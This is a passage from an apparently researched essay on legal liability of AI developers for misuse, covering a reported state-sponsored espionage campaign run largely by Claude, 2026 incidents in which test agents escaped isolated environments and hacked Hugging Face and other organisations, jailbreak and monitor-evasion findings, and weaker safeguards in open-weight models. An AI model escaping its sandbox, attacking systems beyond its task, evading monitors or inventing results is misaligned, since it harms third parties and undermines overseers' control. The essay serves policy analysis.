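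A model might also plan the theft, choosing which server to attack and when. A person who knowingly did that for the thief would be an accomplice. The model's developer isn't one, because it has never heard of the thief or his employer. The developer's share of the responsibility depends on whether it took reasonable steps to keep its model from planning thefts for strangers.

An AI agent, a model set up to use software to carry out many steps toward a goal, might commit a whole theft while the thief sleeps. The thief is no less guilty, since he intended all of it. But if the agent runs on the developer's computers, the developer has many more chances to notice the theft than if the model had answered one question. The developer has no such chance if the thief runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

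However much a model acts on its own, it may refuse to help. A toolmaker can't make a hammer that won't hit people, but a developer can train a model to refuse many harmful requests. This training is imperfect, but doing it is some evidence of care, and a developer that skips it may be careless.

Finally, a model might do something nobody asked for. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to find cheap printer paper, and it breaks into a supplier's computers to look for unpublished discounts. No person intended the break-in, so responsibility could shift furthest toward the developer, though the manager might share it if she had ignored a warning about the agent.

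None of this makes the model itself responsible. A dog that bites someone has acted, but its owner pays the hospital bill. A model has no money, and courts don't treat it as a person. If a human accomplice had stolen the records, we could blame both him and the man who sent him, but when a model steals them, only the people and companies involved can be held responsible.

### Workers who do anything they are told

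In the 2024 online discussion about chainsaws and bazookas, a commenter who defended the bill compared an obedient model to a hired worker. The commenter imagined an employment agency advertising very smart employees who "will do anything you tell them", even if it helps the client commit crimes. The commenter thought the police would soon take an interest in such an agency, and would be right to. The commenter then asked a critic of the bill whether a model should be free to do many things that it would be illegal to hire a person to do. The critic didn't know, and returned to his examples of milling machines and laser cutters.

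The employment agency is a better comparison than the bazooka because its workers are useful. Any good agency supplies skilled people to strangers and can't predict every job they will do. The agency in this comparison is at fault because it sets no limits on which jobs they may do.

But the commenter imagined the worst possible developer. A developer that trains its model to refuse crimes and closes the accounts of people who attempt them is more like an agency that tells its staff to turn down illegal work. If a client still got one of its workers to drive a getaway car, we would want to know how carefully the agency had checked its clients and trained its staff. The comparison therefore supports liability for carelessness but not for all misuse.

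A human worker may also refuse because of his conscience or because he could go to prison. An agency can rely on this to some extent even if it trains its staff badly. A developer can't rely on a model's fear of prison, so it has to use training and monitoring to supply much of the restraint that the law normally relies on workers to have. This is harder for an open-weight developer, because it can't recall a released model and a client can cheaply undo the model's training to refuse.

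### Software that follows instructions

Someone who accepts Midha's view that models are no different from databases will think that talk of agency is a figure of speech. On this view, a model computes an output from an input, as a spreadsheet does, and only the person who typed the input acts. Software has also run unattended for decades. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread by itself through thousands of computers, much faster than he had expected. People blamed Morris rather than the program, and a jury convicted him.

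This view is right that a model's independence doesn't excuse the person who started it. But Morris wrote the instructions his program followed, while someone who uses an agent may type only a sentence. The model works out the rest in ways that depend on its training, so the result depends more on the developer's work when the instruction is shorter.

Calling a model ordinary software excuses its developer only when the model did what its user wanted. If an accounting program pays the same invoice twice, the customer won't accept that the fault is hers because she pressed the button.

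### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation in which a model did what its users wanted. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

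Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It mapped the victims' networks, found weaknesses, broke in, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorized the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and using a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

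These figures measure labor, which is a poor guide to blame. A landlord who spends ten minutes hiring someone to burn down his building is still guilty of arson. People chose whom to spy on and approved each escalation, so the critics were right that the spies were responsible. The operators also had to check the model's work, because it often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results.

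The campaign shows that Claude's safeguards failed for a time, but not that Anthropic was careless. The company says that over ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities. A victim suing Anthropic would need to show that a reasonable developer would have prevented the attack or stopped it sooner. Anthropic's account can't settle that, since the company has an interest in looking careful. But the victim would have to show the same thing if the spies had only asked the model for advice. The model's agency affects which precautions are reasonable, because an agent can do more damage and gives a developer more activity to monitor, but it isn't evidence that the developer neglected those precautions.

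### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' computers without anyone wanting them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal test in which the company gave agents hacking exercises in an isolated environment. The agents left the environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the exercises. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, about 1,200 agents were involved, of which 700 took part in the attack.

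OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The attack didn't even improve the agents' scores. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the grading required more, and they kept attacking for days.

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had gained access to the systems of a total of three real organizations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that supplied the test environment. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several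 hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic's models mostly did the task they were assigned but on the wrong target, while OpenAI's agents strayed from their task and attacked a target nobody had mentioned. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure to train the models properly. That reasonably describes much of what happened, but one model recognized in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company and kept going.

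The distinction hardly matters to the companies whose computers the models entered. Anthropic was responsible for both the training and the testing, although Irregular may share the blame for the test environment.

The incidents also count against the view that models only follow instructions, because agents in similar situations behaved differently. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Anthropic's newest model stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real, though later than the company would have liked. Anthropic warns that its three incidents weren't a controlled comparison, so they are only weak evidence that newer models behave better. They do show that a model can stop partway through a job, which is a behavior developers can try to train into models but manufacturers can't build into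 a hammer.

### From a misused tool to a malfunctioning product

Nobody who used these models wanted them to attack real companies. The developers were running their own tests, so a critic who wants to blame the user can blame either the developer or no one. These incidents are closer to the case of Benjamin Dunham's chipped hammer than to Hildenbrand's assault with a hammer. The maker of Dunham's hammer was liable for how the product behaved, however careful the maker had been.

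Strict product liability isn't a perfect fit. As a16z pointed out in 2024, it begins when a company sells or distributes something, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the attack. But Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was careless, just as a boiler factory's neighbors could if a boiler exploded there, whether or not anyone had bought it.

A jury could find that a company testing its models' hacking skills should have been watching them more closely, even though OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand and warnings look clearer in hindsight. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI also had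 a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but didn't use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI later found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. This suggests that a developer's precautions can greatly reduce the risk. The incident is also weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do the same, because both companies were testing hacking skills with reduced safeguards, while most people use agents for tasks like booking a flight.

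Ball argued in 2025 for protecting developers from lawsuits, but made an exception for a model that escaped from a test and defrauded strangers. A year later, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Someone can accept everything Ball said about electricity and telephones and still think OpenAI should compensate Hugging Face.

### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission began talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in July. It has since sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and asked for more.

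On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of the two companies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January, and that the companies could be fined up to 3 percent of yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

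The companies may have a good defense, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and some lawyers argue that this covers testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Applying the Act is also difficult because it generally covers models on the EU market, and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face never reached that market. But LawAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on July 9, also took part.

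It isn't clear that the Act required OpenAI to report the attack. One harm that makes an incident "serious" is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding. California's SB 53 has a similar gap. LawAI points out that three of the four kinds of incident developers must report require physical harm to have occurred already, so the law often won't cover an agent that escapes and hacks another company. An executive order has directed state officials to recommend a broader definition.

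American prosecutors would have to address the question of intent. Morris was convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and he had meant his program to enter other people's computers. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's. LawAI thinks a case under the Act is plausible, but that courts would have to resolve hard questions about intent and corporate responsibility. It wants Congress to extend the Act explicitly to companies that recklessly cause break-ins through AI agents.

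### Who pays when nobody meant the harm

Weil and Andrew Macurdy, a New Jersey assemblyman, propose a rule for such cases in an article published by LawAI. The developer should pay damages, even if it was careful, when its AI system does something that would be a crime or a civil wrong if a person did it. This applies only if neither the user nor any company that adapted or deployed the model intended the act or was careless. Under this rule, OpenAI would probably owe Hugging Face damages regardless of the missed warnings. The rule wouldn't automatically make Anthropic pay for the espionage campaign, because the spies intended it.

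Macurdy's own bill, A5090, goes further. According to the article, it would let New Jersey's attorney general seek penalties and damages whenever a developer's system engages in criminal conduct. Read literally, the bill would cover the espionage campaign even if Anthropic had taken every reasonable precaution. That makes it closer to Ng's imaginary motor law than anything in SB 1047 is.

Weil and Macurdy's rule would be hardest to apply when the user meant no harm but may have been careless. Suppose a woman tells an agent to get her concert tickets "whatever it takes" and goes to bed, and the agent breaks into the ticket seller's computers. The developer would say her instruction was reckless. She would reply that people talk like this all the time, and that a travel agent given the same instruction wouldn't have broken into the box office. A court would have to decide what people can reasonably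 expect of an agent, as Dunham's jury decided what they can reasonably expect of a hammer.

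## Whether scale and foresight make developers responsible

A model's developer might owe more care than a hammer's maker even if the model only did what its users told it to. The developer can have hundreds of millions of users, and it often knows from its own tests what malicious users could do with the model. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also stop some of them.

### What scale changes

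General-purpose models had hundreds of millions of users by 2024, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024). Copying a model's weights takes only a download, and every copy has any gap in refusals that the original has. A single misuse could also do far more damage than the wrongdoer could pay for.

Other general-purpose products share many of these features:

| Feature | Electric motors | Computers and their software | Search engines | AI models |
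|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company serves very many people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another copy costs almost nothing | No | Software only | Another search is cheap | Yes for weights, but hosting costs money for each request |
| One flaw affects every copy | Only within a design or batch | Often | Yes | Yes |
| The damage can exceed what the wrongdoer owns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row applies even to a box of matches, so it can't explain why a developer should be responsible for more than a motor maker is. The second and third rows mostly distinguish software from hardware. A critic who compares a model to a web browser can fairly say that browsers also have enormous numbers of users, and that we don't hold their developers liable for every online fraud.

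Scale multiplies a model's benefits as well as its harms. If 1,000 people use a model for something useful for every person who uses it to do harm, that ratio can be the same with 10,000 users as with a billion.

Scale lowers the cost per user of some precautions. A hammer maker that adds a better grip pays for it on every hammer. A developer can train a model once to refuse help with nerve agents, give everyone the safer version, and spread the cost of that training across all its users.

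If an attacker with $20,000 does $500 million of damage, victims who sue him can recover at most $1 for every $25,000 they lost. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that he may also be anonymous or living abroad, and they cite research finding that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. These problems make prevention more valuable, but they don't prove that the developer was careless. Ball's worry about victims suing whoever has the most money is reasonable here, because a developer may be able to pay for harm without being to blame for it.

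### The Hand formula

To decide whether a developer should have taken a precaution, we need to compare its cost with the harm it prevents. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. According to the Hand formula, people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

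Nobody knows the real risk, but suppose for illustration that each user of a model has a one-in-ten-billion chance of causing a $500 million disaster with it. The expected harm is 5 cents per user, which comes to $500,000 for a developer with 10 million users and $50 million for one with 1 billion. A precaution that halves the risk prevents $250,000 of expected harm in the first case and $25 million in the second. If it costs $8 million, the smaller developer can reasonably skip it, but the larger one would be careless to do so.

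Precautions can fail, and they can block good uses as well as bad ones. Let *n* be the number of users, *p* the chance that any one of them causes the disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, and *r* the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. Let *F* be the part of the precaution's cost that doesn't depend on the number of users, and *c* the cost per user, including the value of good work it prevents. The precaution is worth taking if

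*F* + *nc* < *nrpL*,

or, dividing by *n*, if

*F*/*n* + *c* < *rpL*.

Only *F*/*n* gets smaller as the number of users grows. The table gives the most that it would be worth spending on the fixed cost, *F*, under different assumptions:

| What the precaution does | 10 million users | 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk | $250,000 | $25 million |
| Works only a fifth as well, cutting the risk by 10 percent | $50,000 | $5 million |
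| Halves the risk but costs each user 1 cent of good work | $150,000 | $15 million |
| Halves the risk but costs each user 3 cents of good work | Nothing | Nothing |

The larger developer should still pay $8 million for the precaution if it prevents a cent's worth of good work per user, but not if attackers usually get around it. If it prevents 3 cents' worth per user, it isn't worth having even if it is free to build, however many users there are. Scale therefore strengthens the case for precautions that a developer pays for once, but not for those whose main drawback is the good work they prevent.

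Safeguards can burden both users and developers. As it prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also uses outside software tools to monitor all of Astra's work for unauthorized behavior, which takes significant computing power, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The computing power required grows as the model is used more.

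The example also depends on risk rising in proportion to the number of users, which may be wrong. Criminals who want help with hacking may be among the first to sign up, while the next 900 million users mostly want recipes and help with homework. In that case, a small developer with a very capable model could pose nearly as much risk as a large one.

The estimate of *p* matters just as much. If the true chance were one in a trillion instead of one in ten billion, halving the risk would be worth only $250,000 even to the developer with a billion users. A developer can't apply the formula sensibly without some idea of what its model lets people do, so the formula's usefulness depends largely on what the developer can find out before release.

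### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Li objected that no developer can predict every possible use of its model. Nobody could imagine every bad outcome that might result from anyone's use of an app built on a model, and Chamber of Progress complained that SB 1047 would make developers do that.

Negligence law generally requires people to foresee a kind of harm, not each way it could happen. A hotel that leaves the gate to its swimming pool open should foresee that a child might fall in, even though it can't know which child or when. Likewise, in the cockpit-door case, Boeing didn't have to foresee the exact plot. Marcus relied on the same idea when he answered Li by pointing to the bill's short list of critical harms.

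Whether a developer can foresee a harm depends on how broadly the harm is described. Any developer can foresee that some user will commit a crime, but knowing that doesn't help it choose a precaution. Nobody can foresee that a particular man in Ohio will try to poison a particular reservoir. A useful description is somewhere in between, such as "someone without training will ask for help making a nerve agent," which is specific enough to suggest a test and a safeguard. This partly answers Ball's complaint that a developer of very general intelligence could foresee practically anything, because most of what it could foresee wouldn't help it choose a precaution.

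Developers had predicted many kinds of misuse by the spring of 2024. Klyman collected 30 developers' acceptable use policies, the rules on what customers may not do with a model, and found 127 different prohibited uses. Twenty-six policies banned misinformation and 26 banned harassment. Anthropic's policy listed 69 prohibited uses. Only seven policies named weapons, but Klyman counted a category only when the wording was nearly identical, so others may have covered weapons with a broader ban.

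A ban on a use shows that the company foresaw that use, but not that the company could have prevented it. Klyman found that such bans are difficult to enforce and that strict enforcement can hinder researchers and other legitimate users.

Klyman also suggests a better comparison than the hammer. Some public libraries let visitors use 3D printers but forbid them to print untraceable guns. A 3D printer has nearly as many uses as a motor, yet the library can foresee this use and make a rule against it. The printer's manufacturer is less able to do so because it doesn't see what people print there. A developer that hosts its own model makes the tool, as the manufacturer does, and can also see how people use it, as the library can.

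### What the developers found

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal.

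Some weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that the model's early test results were so strong that it could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened its security and delayed parts of the model's development. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to take full control of it. OpenAI released the model to the public on September 3 with stronger safeguards, and at first limited its use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

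Critics of SB 1047 objected in 2024 that no developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. OpenAI applied a similar standard in 2026, when it took extra precautions because it had not ruled out a dangerous level of capability. This shows that a developer can use such a standard and still release the model, but it doesn't settle the objection, because OpenAI chose the threshold itself and didn't have to certify its answer under penalty of perjury.

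Anthropic had been more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview that April. Fortune (2026) reported that the company didn't plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company later developed its Fable models to make similar capabilities more widely available, with safeguards that block or limit their work in risky areas. Security teams can apply for fuller access.

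These companies restricted their models because they expected some members of the public to misuse them, whereas hammer makers sell their best hammers to anyone. The companies can hardly argue later that such misuse was unforeseeable, though they can still argue that they took reasonable precautions against it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* credits Anthropic with giving defenders time to prepare, but points out that this worked only because one company chose to act responsibly. A less careful competitor with an equally capable model could have released it to everyone.

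A developer's own tests can also miss dangerous behavior. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that let a model attack the surrounding computers instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. AISI then reported on September 28 that Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. These attacks reach their victims through software they rely on.

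Both findings can be correct, because the two organizations tested different situations. But anyone who looked only at OpenAI's test would have been too optimistic. Outside testing also limits what a developer can later say it didn't foresee. OpenAI, for example, could hardly claim in October that nobody had warned it about this behavior.

### Whether liability discourages testing

A developer that expects victims to quote its test results in court may prefer not to run the tests. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models. One discovers the danger and adds an imperfect safeguard, while the other never tests for it. If courts held developers responsible only for dangers they knew about, the second company would be better off.

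Negligence law reduces this problem because courts also consider what a careful developer would have discovered. A company that never looked for risks may have been careless for that reason alone. SB 1047 would have made its position worse, since the final text required developers to test their models and courts to consider how rigorously a developer had investigated the risks.

Developers still have a reason to skip tests that nobody requires. As Weil argued about new safety techniques, a court is unlikely to blame a developer for skipping something that no competitor does. An alarming result could be very damaging, so the company's lawyers may advise against running the test. Liability could also affect how companies describe their results. OpenAI decides for itself what counts as "Critical", and a company that expects a jury to hear its rating has a reason to choose a milder one.

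American evidence law addresses a similar problem with repairs. If a landlord fixes a staircase after a tenant falls, the tenant generally can't use the repair to prove that the landlord was careless, partly because landlords might otherwise put off repairs. A legislature could give developers similar protection for voluntary tests, but it would have to be narrow because the results may be the victims' best evidence that a developer knew about a danger and did nothing, which is the conduct most worth deterring. A fairer rule might protect a developer that promptly published an alarming result and acted on it.

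There is little direct evidence on whether the threat of liability has discouraged testing. It didn't stop OpenAI from publishing Astra's rating while facing lawsuits over ChatGPT, but those lawsuits mostly concerned other harms, and announcing that a model is unusually powerful is also good advertising. Requiring the most important tests by law would avoid much of the problem, because developers could no longer protect themselves by skipping them.

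### How well safeguards hold

A developer that hosts its model can keep improving the safeguards after release, or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that an open-weight developer permanently loses these options.

Hosted safeguards are far from perfect. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. This isn't an estimate of how often Astra's safeguards fail, because real attempts aren't independent and a determined attacker doesn't choose them at random. But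 it shows why it matters that a hosted developer can notice the first few attempts. The developer can close the account before the tenth, and once it finds a jailbreak that works, it can try to block it for everyone.

Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. These findings raise doubts about how far developers can rely on monitoring, but they are not evidence that Astra usually hides what it is doing, since OpenAI saw fewer violations of safety restrictions overall.

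Open-weight models have generally had much weaker safeguards than closed ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 models from ten major developers, which ranged from refusing under 10 percent of requests about dangerous biology to refusing almost all of them. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Openness is only part of the reason for the difference, because many of the models that seldom refused were old or small.

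In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, but it was much less capable than the leading American models. In a test of 41 software flaws, it didn't exploit any to run whatever code the attacker wants, the most serious kind of attack, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. It completed an attack on a simulated company in one of ten attempts.

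Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish the same weakly defended simulation, in April. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that this estimate didn't predict how soon open models would match the large improvements of April 2026.

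If a comparable open model is only months away, safeguards on a hosted model mainly delay attackers. This reduces the harm the safeguards prevent in the Hand formula, because an attacker can wait for the open model. But a delay of months can be very valuable if defenders use it to fix their software, as they did with PHP. It is less useful against dangers that nobody can fix so quickly, such as a biological weapon.

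### Making open models safer before release

An open-weight developer has to take nearly all of its precautions against misuse before publishing the weights. Trained refusals are a poor precaution. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that existing methods of safety training rarely survive more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. It also reports that removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data, so that the model never learns the material, held up better against tampering than safety training did.

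Filtering training data looks promising, but the evidence is mixed. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the data of open-weight protein models, which work with biological molecules rather than text, removed unwanted abilities with little damage to others, but that these gains might not survive fine-tuning. Filtering is hardest to justify when the knowledge needed for an attack is also needed for good work. For example, a model that had never learned how software breaks would be little help in fixing it.

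Withholding the weights is more reliable, but it gives up all the benefits of an open release, which are considerable. AISI notes that people can run open models privately, adapt them to their own needs and rely on them not to change. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long test would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a somewhat less capable open model.

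Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, gave an example of a benefit that no careful developer would have planned. Answers from the Chinese model Qwen 2 had denied that detention camps for Uyghurs existed. After someone fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of its original training time, its answers described the camps and reports of torture in them. Howard concluded that developers can't control how others change an open model. He wanted the law to regulate deployment, meaning running a system that people use, but not the release of weights. He argued that weights are only a list of numbers and do no harm until someone runs them.

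Model weights do no harm until someone uses them, but the same is true of fertilizer. Regulating deployment works when the person deploying the model is a clinic or a bank. A criminal running a downloaded copy won't obey the rules, and Howard's own example shows how cheaply he could remove the safeguards. A law-abiding company's last chance to prevent that kind of misuse is when it decides whether to release the weights.

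Not every open release is careless. If several equally capable open models are already available, withholding another prevents very little misuse and loses most of the benefits. The first company to publish a model with a dangerous new capability has the most reason to hesitate. Lofgren's worry about harmless models is also much easier to answer if a developer can test whether its model adds anything to what attackers already have.

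### Who can reduce the risk most cheaply

Curl and Rozenshtein describe the "least-cost avoider" principle in accident law, which holds that the person who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost should be liable for it. They suggest that for deliberate misuse this may be the user, who chooses whether to do harm. In one sense that is obviously right, because an attacker can prevent the harm at no cost by not attacking.

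But the principle is meant to put liability where it will change what people do. The threat of a lawsuit won't deter a terrorist who expects to die in his own attack. Punishing such people is still right, but if the threat of punishment won't stop them, we also need to know which law-abiding person or company could stop them most cheaply.

Who is best placed to prevent harm depends on the danger. Email providers are well placed to stop phishing, and the company that builds a clinic's assistant is well placed to stop it from mixing up patients. A developer that hosts its own model is usually best placed to stop it from helping with nerve agents, because the developer can test the model and add a safeguard once for everyone who uses it. If 5,000 business customers each had to do this separately, they would repeat the same work, and most would do it badly.

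Curl and Rozenshtein warn that rules far from the final use tend to be blunt. A safeguard in the model may also block a scientist working on a vaccine, while a product builder can check who the scientist is. The two precautions work well together, since the developer can turn a dangerous capability off by default and let a laboratory supplier, for instance, offer it to customers whose identities it has verified. The cheapest way to prevent a harm may therefore involve more than one company, and negligence law does not require us to pick only one.

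Firms that modify existing models make it harder to assign responsibility. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, explain that such a firm can increase the danger by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, possibly by accident. The firm knows what it changed but may know little about how the original model works, and the original developer can't predict every change. Because far more firms modify models than develop them, imposing the same heavy duties on every modifier would be expensive and would burden small firms most.

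SB 1047 exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Wiener argued that this threshold reflected the open-source community's concerns. The exemption would have protected hobbyists and most small firms, but spending is a crude measure of danger because removing safeguards is so cheap. Williams and colleagues would require original developers to take precautions against dangerous modifications and would give everyone voluntary guidance. They would add duties for particular modifiers only if those modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

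Suppose a drug company fine-tunes an open model on its own unpublished virology research, then publishes the new weights without testing them. The original developer may have filtered its training data and tested its model thoroughly, but it cannot know what the drug company added. The drug company can prevent the harm most easily, regardless of how much it spent on fine-tuning. If it had only downloaded a model that was already dangerous and changed its tone, the original developer would bear most of the responsibility.
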